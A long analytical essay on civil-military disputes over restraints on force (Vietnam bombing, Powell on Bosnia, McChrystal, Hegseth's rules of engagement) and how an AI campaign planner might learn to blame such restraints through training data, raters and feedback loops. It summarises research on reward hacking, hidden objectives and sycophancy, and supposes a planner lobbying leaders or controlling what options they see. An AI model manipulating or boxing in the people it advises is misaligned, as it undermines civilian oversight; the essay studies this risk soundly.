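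### Bombing targets in North Vietnam

The Joint Chiefs wanted a fast, heavy air campaign against North Vietnam. President Johnson and McNamara instead chose targets from the Chiefs' lists, often at a Tuesday lunch that the chairman did not regularly attend until late 1967. They also restricted strikes around Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border. The National Interest's *Enough Blame to Go Round*, a review of a book on the Joint Chiefs, calls some of the results absurd. For example, pilots could not attack anti-aircraft missile sites inside the no-strike zones.

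In August 1967 Senator John Stennis held closed hearings at which Admiral Sharp, the Joint Chiefs and other commanders argued for more targets and fewer restrictions. McNamara replied that Johnson had approved 302 of the 359 targets the Chiefs had recommended, and that bombing the rest would not shorten the war. He was claiming, in effect, that lifting the remaining restraints would gain almost nothing. A count of targets can't establish that, because the remaining 57 included ports that the officers considered especially valuable.

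On August 9, the day the hearings opened, Johnson approved 16 more targets, including some near Hanoi and the Chinese border. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that he was trying to reduce the hearings' impact. Stennis's subcommittee sided with the officers, and Johnson approved further targets that fall, though he never allowed the Navy to mine Haiphong.

The senators had every right to question the officers, who answered openly. But the Chiefs had been making the same requests to Johnson for years, so he learned little from their testimony. Its main effect was to make those requests politically harder to refuse.

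### Powell on Bosnia

Powell's campaign over Bosnia was more public, and he wanted leaders to stay out of a limited war altogether. In September 1992, while Serb forces were besieging Sarajevo, he told the New York Times that he distrusted any proposal for "limited" or "surgical" force. After the paper criticized him in an editorial, he replied with an article, *Why Generals Get Nervous*. He published it while chairman of the Joint Chiefs, weeks before a presidential election in which one candidate, Bill Clinton, had suggested air strikes.

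President George H. W. Bush also opposed intervention, so Powell was defending existing policy. But Powell's public stand made it harder for Clinton to change that policy after taking office. In White House meetings in 1993, he kept arguing that leaders should first settle on a political goal. In his memoir, Powell recalls Madeleine Albright, the ambassador to the United Nations, asking what the point was of having a superb military if they couldn't use it. Clinton considered air strikes that spring but dropped the idea after European allies objected.

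In 1995, after Powell had retired, NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces for about two weeks, and a peace agreement followed within months. This is evidence against Powell's general distrust of limited force. But Croatian and Bosnian troops were advancing at the same time, so the bombing alone does not explain the agreement.

### The leaked assessment of 2009

A president's ceiling on troop numbers is also a political restraint. In August 2009, General McChrystal sent Washington an assessment of the war in Afghanistan. It warned that failing to reverse the insurgents' momentum within a year could make them impossible to defeat. Someone leaked it to Bob Woodward, and the Washington Post published it in September, while President Barack Obama was still reviewing the strategy. McChrystal then asked for about 40,000 more troops. On October 1, answering a question in London, he publicly rejected the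 kind of narrower strategy Vice President Joe Biden favored. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates responded that advice to the president should be candid but private.

Obama complained that the military had given him only one real option. In December he approved 30,000 more troops, most of what McChrystal had requested. He also announced that withdrawals would begin in July 2011, a deadline McChrystal had not requested.

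McChrystal pressed for more troops just after he had restricted air strikes in order to protect civilians. An officer can want one limit lifted and another tightened for the same military reasons, and an AI planner with a good model of the war might do the same. Sorting advisers by whether they like limits would therefore be a mistake.

### What researchers have found about officers' advice

In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), the political scientist Richard Betts found that military leaders were generally no more aggressive than civilian advisers when advising on whether to use force. But once the government had decided to fight, officers usually wanted to use more force than civilians did. Betts also found that military advice influenced presidents most when it opposed intervention.

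Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi found a similar pattern in *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), using surveys of officers and civilian elites from the late 1990s. The officers were less willing than civilians who had never served to fight for humanitarian goals, but the groups differed less over traditional threats, such as an attack on an ally. If the country did fight, the officers wanted fewer limits on how it fought. Feaver and Gelpi also found that from 1816 to 1992, the United States started fewer military disputes when more of its political leaders were veterans, but used more force in the ones it started. Much else changed over those 176 years, so this result is weaker evidence about the effects of military experience.

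Both studies suggest that officers are most likely to resist limits after a war has begun, which is when leaders would often consult an AI campaign planner. Unlike the officers, a planner scored only on winning would not be rewarded for advising against starting the war, unless its developers let it recommend staying out and scored that choice.

Researchers in the same survey project asked whether officers should stay neutral, advise, advocate or "insist" on various matters. The historian Richard Kohn writes in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States Today* (2002) that a majority chose "insist" for some of the most important matters, including rules of engagement and an exit strategy.

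The answer is ambiguous, though Kohn found it alarming. An officer who chose "insist" may have meant that officers should argue hard in private and then obey. Commanders also write much of the rules of engagement, so insisting on what goes into them is partly a demand to do their own job.

### Do leaders have a right to be wrong?

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver argues that civilians in a democracy have a right to be wrong. Officers may know more about war and should warn leaders of mistakes, but voters gave the decision to the civilians. If officers could override every decision they thought mistaken, civilians would control only the decisions that officers agreed with.

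H. R. McMaster, an Army officer and historian, argued in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that the Joint Chiefs knew Johnson's gradual strategy was unsound but failed to say so forcefully to him or to Congress. He blamed Johnson and McNamara for deceit and arrogance, and the Chiefs for rivalry and silence.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Feaver wants officers to speak up before a decision and obey afterward, while McMaster's complaint is mostly that the Chiefs did not speak up. They differ on what an officer should do after leaders have heard the advice and rejected it. As The National Interest notes, McMaster implies that the Chiefs should have done more, such as resigning, but never says exactly what or when.

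The reviewer raises good objections to resignation. General George Marshall and Admiral Ernest King thought President Roosevelt's plan to land in North Africa in 1942 was a serious mistake, but it is hard to argue that both should have resigned. Conscripts and junior officers have no similar right to leave over a bad strategy, though they are the ones who die carrying it out. The reviewer also finds no evidence that the Chiefs had a consistent alternative for Vietnam beyond more force and fewer limits. They would still have had a duty to speak up, but doing so might not have prevented defeat.

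Officers who object to political restraints may sometimes be right. Chávez and Gannon (2023), in *Fighting in the War Room*, describe a camp of "professional supremacists," who think that civilian meddling and ignored military advice are the main dangers. They also give reason to doubt that restraints always serve the nation. In data on American operations from 1989 to 2021, presidents with higher disapproval ratings used more high-tech means of force, which put fewer troops at risk. Chávez and Gannon attribute this to the wish to avoid electoral harm. A restraint might therefore do more to protect a president's electoral chances than to prevent a wider war.

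Even then, the officer does not gain the authority to lift the restraint. The usual roles were reversed in the Iraq "surge" of 2007, when President George W. Bush sent more troops against the advice of much of the military. If officers had the final say on force levels, they could have blocked that increase too. Feaver, who defended Bush's right to decide, had worked on the White House staff during the review.

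An AI planner should follow Feaver's rule on obedience and avoid the silence McMaster described. A planner trained never to criticize a restraint would be as unhelpful as McMaster's Chiefs. Chávez and Gannon also list ways in which officers "box in" presidents, such as leaking, delaying orders and controlling the flow of information. A planner may be unable to leak to reporters, but it could easily control the flow of information because it would draft the options.

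### Comparing officers with a planner

The table compares the influences on an officer's advice with their nearest equivalents in a planner.

| Influence | Officers | AI planner |
|---|---|---|
| Career | Hope of promotion, fear of dismissal or blame | No career, but developers keep the versions that perform well |
| Service pride | Loyalty to a service and its way of fighting | No loyalty, but it may repeat a service's views from its training data |
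| Grief for the dead | Memories of troops killed under a restraint | No grief, but friendly deaths may lower its score |
| Professional ethics | Norms of candor and obedience | Only what developers train or build in |
| Legal duty | Must obey lawful orders and can face court-martial | None; the people who use it are responsible |
| Rivalry between services | Each service may favor its own weapons | None inside one system, though its users may have rivalries |
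| Independent voices | Several chiefs and regional commanders | Possibly one model in many headquarters |

Pride, grief and fear of blame, which only a person can have, help explain why the officers' complaint was so bitter and why it lasted for decades after the war. But the basic complaint requires only that a planner be responsible for the military result and not the political one.

Chávez and Gannon quote a passage from Obama's memoir in which he told General Petraeus that he would also want to finish the mission if he had Petraeus's job, but that a president had to consider a bigger picture. Obama attributed their disagreement to their different jobs, not to pride or ambition. An AI planner scored only on military success has a job as narrow as Petraeus's, and it could gain from lobbying civilian leaders even without human motives.

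Some human motives also discourage officers from complaining about political restraints. An officer's respect for civilian control can stop him from leaking a report, and the prospect of more dead soldiers can make him advise against a war. An AI adviser without an officer's pride and grief would not automatically be more restrained, because it would also lack his professional ethics unless developers built in a substitute.

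Rivalry between the services can wreck joint planning, but it also gives a president advisers who are eager to find faults in each other's plans. The National Interest's reviewer recounts one example of this rivalry, in which General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, shouted at the Army chief that he would shoot down his helicopters.

A single planner used everywhere could remove that check. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that in May the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI models on its most classified networks from one to eight. That is an improvement, but eight suppliers may not provide eight independent opinions. If *n* advisers make errors of the same size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, then averaging their estimates is worth about as much as averaging

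n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With eight models and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to only 1.2. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 3.3. Nobody has published the correlation for campaign planners, but models trained on much the same military writing could easily make the same mistake about a restraint.

### When the leader wants fewer limits

Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, a former Army National Guard officer, the pressure to loosen rules has come largely from the civilian side. This does not fit the comparison so far, in which civilians impose restraints and officers resent them. On September 30, 2025, Hegseth told hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement." On March 2, 2026, two days after the United States began bombing Iran, he promised "maximum authorities" and "no stupid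 rules of engagement," according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026).

Hegseth did not mean that the forces had no rules, and he later told senators that the military follows the law. But the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US* (2026) reports that he signed a directive early in his tenure easing restrictions on air strikes and special operations.

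Hegseth's defenders point to speed. General Alex Grynkewich, then director of operations for the Joint Staff, said that delegating authority to commanders allowed faster strikes on a wider range of targets in Yemen in 2025. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Washington Examiner that it is good "to constrain the warfighter as little as possible." RUSI's *Not Business as Usual*, an analysis from a British defense institute, criticizes his tone but says that administrations commonly debate rules of engagement and that such debate is healthy.

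Critics answer that the rules of engagement connect force to policy and law. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) objects that Hegseth made these remarks after weakening the offices meant to ensure that troops obey the laws of war. The Just Security article argues that he has a junior officer's view of the rules, because he served at a level where troops receive them as a short list of orders without the reasons.

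Many senior officers also disagreed with Hegseth. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that he polled commanders in early 2025 about a program that helped them avoid harming civilians. All three options he offered would have cut the program. Nine commanders chose the smallest cut, and two rejected all three options and asked to keep the whole program. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would make American strikes less efficient because forces would misidentify more targets. Hegseth cut the program to a small remnant anyway.

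The program was a staff of experts, not a restraint. General Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, said in NPR's *Pentagon closing offices focused on reducing civilian casualties* (2025) that its purpose was to inform commanders, not to constrict them. The poll is still strong evidence that officers do not want every safeguard removed. They defended this one largely on military grounds.

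The effects of the looser approach are harder to establish. American strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed 153 civilians, a toll that ProPublica says the Pentagon's annual report confirmed. On February 28, 2026, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Early reports said American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible, but at the end of August Central Command said its investigation was still ongoing. Nobody has shown that looser rules, the staff cuts or AI caused the strike. American forces also hit a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and killed an innocent Afghan family in 2021, under administrations with tighter policies.

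The Iran war is also a poor test of whether removing limits wins wars. In April, Hegseth said that it had produced a decisive result in weeks and contrasted it with Vietnam. By late August there was still no agreement, and Mother Jones' *New Report* (2026) reported that more than 50,000 troops remained on alert in case the president ordered new attacks. A critic could cite this as proof that fewer limits do not bring victory, but a defender of removing limits could reply that one was still in place, because the United States had sent no ground troops into Iran, at least in the war's first week. Some limit remains in almost every war, so anyone determined to blame restraints can usually find one.

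Civilian leaders can also disagree about who may remove a safeguard. Congress had required the Pentagon to maintain a center for protecting civilians. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had begun shutting down the program without a formal decision. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll attributed some of the disruption to reorganization. By August, officials were proposing to rebuild the staff from roughly two dozen to about 70, though NPR's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) reported that Hegseth had not yet approved this. Telling an AI planner to serve "the principal" would not settle whether it should follow Hegseth's preference or Congress's law.

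### What a planner adds when the leader already agrees

A planner has no reason to lobby a leader who is already going to lift a restraint, but it can still do harm just by agreeing. Tests that measure only pressure on reluctant leaders would miss this, even if the planner's reports were badly biased.

An AI planner's agreement may look like independent confirmation even if the planner would have recommended lifting the limit whatever the facts. An official can still quote its estimate to Congress or to doubtful generals. The commanders in Hegseth's poll could put their objections in writing. A leader who replaced some of their advice with an AI planner's would receive fewer such objections.

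Research on chatbot users makes this worry more concrete. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes a February 2026 Princeton paper on chatbots that tend to agree with their users. The researchers found that a popular chatbot's default behavior made people more confident but no closer to the truth. Wharton researchers reported in January that people sometimes rely on a model's judgment even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender." Neither finding comes from tests on commanders planning a war.

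An experiment closer to military work suggests that deference to AI depends on experience with it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, a tendency that leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public and had nothing at stake, but the result gives some reason to worry that a leader who has seen a few impressive demonstrations would rely on AI too much.

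An AI planner's speed could make deference worse. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude, through the Maven system, to help generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran campaign. Many people shared that work, planners had prepared many of the targets long before, and the task was targeting rather than campaign planning. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks of any conflict, commanders work through their target lists and begin demanding more. A planner that can quickly supply new targets makes it easier to continue a bombing campaign that is not achieving its political aim.

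The law leaves responsibility with people. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by CNN's Sean Lyngaas, cites a Pentagon official as saying that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not "within the software itself." After a mistaken strike, investigators would ask whether the commander reasonably relied on the intelligence, including anything an AI system produced. That gives commanders a reason to question a recommendation to strike. A president who follows a planner's advice to lift a restraint faces no similar investigation and would answer mainly to Congress and the voters.

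## What training on military doctrine could teach a planner

Developers can train an AI planner on what war colleges teach. The planner could pick up military views from the general text that every language model learns from, further training on military documents, manuals it looks up while it works, and officers' ratings of its answers. Some of these texts present concentrated force as the normal way to win, while others present limits on force as part of winning.

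### Manuals that favor mass and the offensive

The U.S. Army first listed its *principles of war* in 1921, and officers still learn nine of them: objective, offensive, mass, maneuver, economy of force, unity of command, security, surprise and simplicity. "Offensive" means seizing the initiative and keeping it. "Mass" means concentrating combat power where and when it will do most to decide the outcome. Summers named most of the chapters in the second half of *On Strategy* after these principles, in effect using them as a checklist to judge the Vietnam War.

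A planner that used the same checklist would mark Johnson's ban on ground operations in Laos as violating the principle of the offensive, and his gradual bombing as violating the principle of mass. Nothing on the list refers directly to the risk of war with China. The officers' complaint can be stated in terms of these principles, but the principles don't prove it, because they don't require unlimited force. Economy of force means using as little force as possible on secondary efforts, and a careful reader could argue that keeping China out of the war was part of the objective.

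*Avoiding Vietnam* (Crane, 2002) traces how the Army rewrote its main operations manual after the Vietnam War. General William DePuy, who oversaw the 1976 edition, wanted to "expunge" Vietnam and prepare for a Soviet attack in Europe. The 1982 edition added Clausewitz and an appendix on the principles of war. The 1986 edition opened with a sentence that contradicts the all-or-nothing view of force: "All military operations pursue and are governed by political objectives." It mentioned Vietnam only twice, in passing, and the 1993 edition gave insurgency and counterinsurgency three paragraphs.

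As Crane describes them, these manuals said too little about Vietnam to teach a planner the officers' complaint directly, but they could still mislead it about guerrilla war. A model that learned about war mainly from them would plan for an enemy with tanks and supply lines, against whom more firepower usually helps. If it planned the same way against guerrillas, it would leave out the backlash that Dell and Querubin measured in South Vietnam and overestimate the harm done by every limit on strikes.

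### Manuals that treat limits as normal

The Marine Corps wrote its *Small Wars Manual* of 1940 after long interventions in Nicaragua, Haiti and the Dominican Republic. The manual told officers to seek "decisive results with the least application of force" and to treat the population with tolerance and sympathy. It also warned that diplomacy continues during a small war and that the State Department exercises "a constant and controlling influence over the military operations," so for Marines trained on it, political restraints were a normal part of operations.

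In December 2006, during the war in Iraq, the Army and the Marine Corps published a counterinsurgency manual, FM 3-24. Crane, who had urged the Army four years earlier to relearn the subject, led the writing team. Its list of paradoxes includes "Sometimes, the more force is used, the less effective it is" and the idea that doing nothing is sometimes the best reaction. The same year, the Joint Chiefs' manual on operations added restraint, perseverance and legitimacy to the nine principles of war. It defines restraint as preventing the unnecessary use of force, and legitimacy as keeping legal and moral authority for the operation.

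Texts like FM 3-24 are less of a safeguard than they seem. The manual recommends using less force largely to avoid backlash, which is a military reason. A planner could learn that lesson perfectly and still object to Johnson's ban on invading North Vietnam, which had little to do with winning over villagers.

Joint doctrine also uses the word "restraint" in two senses. In the planning manual it means a prohibition, and in the operations manual it means a virtue that commanders should practice. A model could correctly define the virtue on a test and still treat a prohibition as an obstacle.

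The newest doctrine is also mixed. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting manual, which sets out how the forces decide what to attack. The text is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried its account. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that faster wars may require fully autonomous systems. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm, warns against relying too heavily on AI, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. A planner trained on the manual could find support for both speed and caution. It would find less about whether a president's limits are wise, because the manual covers targets, not whole campaigns.

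### What the schools taught about Vietnam

The Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth trains mid-career officers. Mrozek (1988), in *The US Air Force after Vietnam*, went through the college's course catalogs and found little about the Vietnam War, which most of its students had just fought in. The 1972–73 course ran for 38 weeks and 1,430 academic hours, of which only a few dealt explicitly with Vietnam. Instructors set their main insurgency exercise in Venezuela and used Southeast Asia in the leadership course as an example of drug abuse and racial tension.

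The college taught a two-hour case study on Vietnam in 1974–75 and a separate course on it in 1983–84. The students seem to have been more interested in the subject than the college was. In a seminar on officers' responsibility in the spring of 1975, as South Vietnam was collapsing, they talked about little besides Vietnam.

The professional journals that Mrozek checked were similar. Of the 37 full-length articles in the *Naval War College Review* from mid-1972 to mid-1973, one dealt with Vietnam. From mid-1977 to mid-1980, three of more than 165 did, and those were about prisoners of war and the code of conduct. When instructors at Leavenworth tried to revive courses on counterinsurgency in the 1980s, they asked the Special Operations School at Fort Bragg for material. Crane reports that the staff there had received orders in the 1970s to throw away their files, so no developer can now train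 a planner on them.

*On Strategy* filled much of this gap after 1981. According to Crane, it became a key part of the curriculum at Leavenworth, the Marine Corps staff college and all the war colleges. But in his acknowledgments, Summers mentions only selected seminars at two of these, the National and Naval War Colleges. At the Air War College, the faculty and every student in the class of 1983 received a copy.

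Crane, who taught history at West Point for nine years, found that cadets and officers up to the rank of major often misread Summers's book as excusing the military from blame, although Summers had criticized the military too. Instructors had to work hard to correct them. A language model could pick up the same misreading, with no instructor to notice it, from reviews and online retellings, which may well outnumber copies of the book in its training data.

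Some military authors disagreed with Summers. Andrew Krepinevich blamed the defeat on the Army's own training and doctrine, and William Darryl Henderson pointed to weak cohesion within combat units. Charles Brower argued that Johnson had stated a consistent aim, an independent and non-communist South Vietnam, and had given specific guidance on the means he would commit to achieving it. A model would be exposed to these arguments if it were trained on the whole debate, but not if it were trained only on manuals.

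### From the library to the model

In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, a model learns from trillions of *tokens* (words or parts of words) by predicting which comes next. Army manuals make up very little of this text. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, which came to about 80 million tokens. That would be 0.008 percent of even a one-trillion-token training set.

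At this stage, histories, memoirs, newspaper columns and film scripts about Vietnam probably have more influence than the manuals. They contain both the officers' complaint and the replies to it, and nobody has published a count of either. The wording of a request may determine which one a model produces. A model asked to write as a frustrated air commander in 1967 will probably produce the complaint, regardless of what it would write for a historian.

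The balance changes when developers train a finished model further on military text. The Army research center where Ruiz and Sell work built TRACLM, a family of small models. For the third version, the center had another language model turn the Army publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, then mixed them with about 300,000 general ones. More than 60 percent of the examples in this stage therefore came from Army material.

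But most of that material has nothing to do with strategy. Field manuals made up only about 7 percent of the collection, and doctrine publications about 1 percent. TRACLM may have learned more about Army administration than about when to use force.

Ruiz and Sell present a sample answer from TRACLM as an example of perfect recall. Asked for the Army's eight principles of sustainment, the model listed them but put "awareness" where the manual has "integration." A model trained heavily on doctrine can still misstate it, and reciting a principle correctly would not show that the model applies it.

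EdgeRunner AI, which makes models for military laptops and phones, trained an open OpenAI model on a larger collection of 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents and websites (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025, *EdgeRunner 20B*). One language model summarized each document, a second wrote the questions and answers, and a third repaired or discarded the weak ones. The third model's criteria included doctrinal accuracy, which is sensible for a reference tool but might exclude answers that criticize doctrine, as Krepinevich did.

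Less is known about Defense Llama, which Scale AI built from Meta's Llama 3. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* lists military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policies on armed conflict and AI ethics among the model's training texts, without giving amounts. If that is right, the model was also trained on the legal limits on force. But the description is marketing. When defending an advertisement for the product, the company told The Intercept (2024) that its marketing is not intended to represent the product's capabilities accurately.

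Planning staffs also use general commercial models, as Denzel's team used Claude. The companies that make these models disclose little about the military texts in their training data. Doctrine can still reach such a model through *retrieval*, in which software splits a library of documents into passages, finds the ones closest to the user's question, and gives them to the model with the question.

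If a staff asked why a campaign against guerrillas was stalling, and the library held the operations manual but not FM 3-24, the counterinsurgency manual, the model would be given passages about mass and the offensive to answer from. Retrieval is also the easiest stage to correct. EdgeRunner's software links to the passages behind an answer, so an officer can see what is missing and add it the same day. Retrieval can also supply doctrine that pretraining could not have included, such as any edition of the targeting manual newer than the 2018 one, which is the only edition now available to the public.

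### Officers' ratings

Developers often finish training a model by having people compare its answers, then training it to produce the kind those people prefer. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* describes using data from the company's own experts for this. Dan Tadross, who ran Scale's federal business and served in the Marine Corps Reserve, explained the need for it in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). He said an officer planning an operation, even in an exercise, will slam the laptop closed if the model answers, "You should seek a diplomatic solution."

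He has a point, because an officer ordered to write a plan needs a plan. But if raters marked down every mention of diplomacy, they could teach a campaign planner to leave diplomacy out even when a leader needed to hear about it. Tadross's account doesn't show that this happened with Defense Llama. He described the ratings as a way to set the model's tone, with examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides.

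Ratings can also turn a narrow majority into near-unanimity. Suppose that officers compare two explanations of a failed campaign, one blaming a restraint and the other blamin­g poor information about targets, and 60 percent prefer the first. A common method gives the preferred answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training then reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of that answer by

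e^(0.41/β),

where β sets how strongly the developers hold the model to its earlier behavior. If the model began by giving each explanation half the time and β is 1, it ends up blaming the restraint 60 percent of the time, just as the officers do. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and it blames the restraint 98 percent of the time.

The generals Kinnard surveyed disagreed among themselves about almost everything he asked. A planner trained on ratings from such a group could give every leader the majority's answer without indicating that 40 percent of the raters thought otherwise.

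### Experiments with training documents

A model can learn what a document contains without acting on it. To test whether reading about an outlook changes a model's behavior, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on different amounts of text about AI systems. Adding many synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly made the models misbehave noticeably more. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the models' misalignment score from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

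Hu, Wright and colleagues reported a related result from Anthropic in January 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score by cheating on a task. The documents discussed whether Claude tends to do this but contained no examples of it. Training on them made the cheating more or less common, depending on the documents. The researchers call the work preliminary.

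In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that the systems that score AI answers have dozens of odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to act on most of these preferences, and it began to act on others it had only read about. This is the closest parallel to an officer who learns a doctrine from books, practices part of it in exercises and then applies the rest.

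What a model has read about a behavior can also affect how far that behavior spreads. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned reward hacking went on to misbehave in other ways. According to the summary, this wider misbehavior disappeared when pretraining-style documents broke the link between reward hacking and being bad. Standard safety training had worked less well, because the model behaved in chat-like exchanges but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. Likewise, a planner that gives a balanced answer when asked about political restraints might plan differently when it runs a campaign simulation alone.

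In one comparison, however, training on military text barely changed a model's willingness to answer military questions. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested models on questions that Army veterans had written as realistic requests a model might refuse. OpenAI's original model refused 97.0 percent of them, and EdgeRunner 20B, the version trained on 1.6 million military records, refused 96.7 percent.

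This is evidence that a model can gain military knowledge while keeping its old dispositions. It is not decisive, because OpenAI had specifically trained the original model to refuse dangerous requests, and EdgeRunner's developers were trying to add knowledge, not change behavior. No company is known to have trained a model to hold a firm view on the bombing of Haiphong, so such a view may be easier to shift.

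### What would carry over to doctrine

The experiments suggest only that text that merely describes a behavior can make a model more or less likely to show it, and that later training may not erase the effect. Developers therefore can't assume that training texts will inform a planner without changing how it behaves.

The claim that reading about mass and the offensive would lead a planner to blame restraints is conjecture. None of these experiments used military doctrine or measured how a model treats limits set by a leader. Most of the documents were about AI systems, so a model could take them as information about how it should behave, whereas doctrine describes what human commanders should do. A model instructed to act as a joint planner might apply doctrine to itself, but nobody has tested this. Tice and colleagues also deliberately raised the share of their documents in the training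 data, while the manuals are a tiny fraction of ordinary pretraining text.

Further training on a narrow collection of military texts, followed by ratings from officers who share one view, is the most plausible way a planner could learn to treat political restraints as costs to be removed. A developer could test this cheaply by training copies of one small model on different sets of manuals and asking each copy to explain the same failed campaign.

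### When a planner's reports train the next one

Units write after-action reports, which staffs collect in lessons-learned files. If AI planners wrote the reports and developers trained later planners on the files, a mistaken explanation could pass from one generation of planners to the next.

Parts of this loop exist. TRACLM and EdgeRunner 20B were both trained on questions and answers that other models had written, although these were based on human documents. A Scale AI press release (2024) about testing language models for the Pentagon lists organizing findings from after-action reports as an example use. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about military uses of such models. Its answers supported using them to write after-action summaries, though a language model's output is weak evidence of what language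 models can do. There is no public record of AI-written reports entering the training data of a campaign planner.

Simple arithmetic shows what could happen if they did. Suppose, with invented figures, that human reports blame a restraint for 30 percent of failures and that this is the correct share. Each new planner reproduces the share it finds in its training files and adds 5 percentage points, perhaps because a restraint is easy to delete in a simulation. If AI systems write a fraction *a* of the files, the share settles at

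0.30 + 0.05 ÷ (1 − a).

| Share of reports written by AI | Failures blamed on a restraint in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Half | 40% |
| 80 percent | 55% |
| 90 percent | 80% |

The loop magnifies an error that the planners introduce, and it would do the same if they tended to excuse restraints instead. If each planner added nothing, the share would stay at 30 percent however many reports AI systems wrote. Labeling AI-written reports and leaving them out of training would hold the figure at 35 percent, unless the officers who write the remaining reports have begun to copy the planner's explanations.

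Human armies also distort their records. Crane contrasts French and American studies of their wars in Indochina and Vietnam. After losing Indochina, the French command drew on 1,400 reports by officers of all ranks and published a frank account of its failures. Generals wrote most of the American Army's Vietnam studies of the 1970s, obviously aiming to praise their own organizations, though the studies also contain sharp criticism. In one of them, Colonel Francis Kelly of the Special Forces observes that officers in Vietnam had to consider the political consequences of military decisions, which the average professional was "unaccustomed" to doing.

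An institution with many authors may be less likely to produce a Kelly or a Krepinevich if one model drafts the reports for every headquarters. Tadross told DefenseScoop that he expects tools like Defense Llama to reduce the number of people at headquarters who pull data together for commanders. Most of that work is drudgery, but the people who do it are also the most likely to notice when the data don't fit the official explanation. The Pentagon is spending more on such tools. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon had increased a $100 million contract with Scale to $500 million, for help sifting data and making decisions.

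### Correcting a planner's education

A planner trained on all of American doctrine would read about restraint, legitimacy and political control as well as mass, which makes a crude preference for force less likely. But access to a text doesn't determine whether a person or a model will apply it. American officers in Vietnam had access to much the same doctrine. The *Small Wars Manual* was already 25 years old when Johnson sent combat troops there, yet DePuy, then a member of his staff, urged Westmoreland to persuade the Marines to give up their small village units in favor of large operations.

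A stronger reply is that developers can retrain a model much faster than an army can retrain its officers. Training the third version of TRACLM took 26 hours, or about 72 including the time to generate its questions and answers. The Army published FM 3-24 more than thirty years after it withdrew from Vietnam. If the model was small, a developer who found that a planner blamed restraints too often could correct it within days.

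Larger models take longer to retrain, and results from Tice and colleagues suggest that a view acquired in pretraining can outlast later corrections. Fast retraining can also be misused. When Hegseth proposed to cut the civilian protection program, commanders objected in writing, and he could not have changed their beliefs in a week. A leader who disliked an AI planner's caution could order a new version without it and would face no objection from the old one.

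Developers could also balance the training data, but equal numbers of pages on each side would not help much. A planner that gave the operations manual and FM 3-24 the same weight in every war would use too much force against guerrillas and perhaps too little against tanks. It needs to learn how to identify the kind of war it is planning for and why each limit exists.

Case histories could teach this better than lists of principles. Developers could include the bombed hamlets of South Vietnam alongside cases in which a limit did cause a failure. Without the second kind, a planner might learn to excuse every restraint, which would make its reports just as unreliable. Someone would have to decide which explanation of each case is correct before a model could learn from it, and historians still disagree about the case of Johnson's refusal to invade North Vietnam.

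## How language models have behaved in simulated crises and under rules

Since 2024, researchers have let language models run imaginary countries in wargames to measure how much force they choose, and have tested whether they obey the laws of war. The models have often escalated, sometimes to nuclear weapons, though one held back for whole games while it was losing. None of these researchers placed a planner under a political restraint imposed by a civilian leader, let the campaign fail and then asked the planner why it failed.

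A tendency to escalate is different from a tendency to blame restraints. A model that escalates readily might still report accurately that a restraint did little harm, and a cautious model might wrongly blame a restraint for a defeat. Colin Powell, similarly, was reluctant to go to war but distrusted limits on how to fight one.

### The 2024 wargames and the CSIS benchmark

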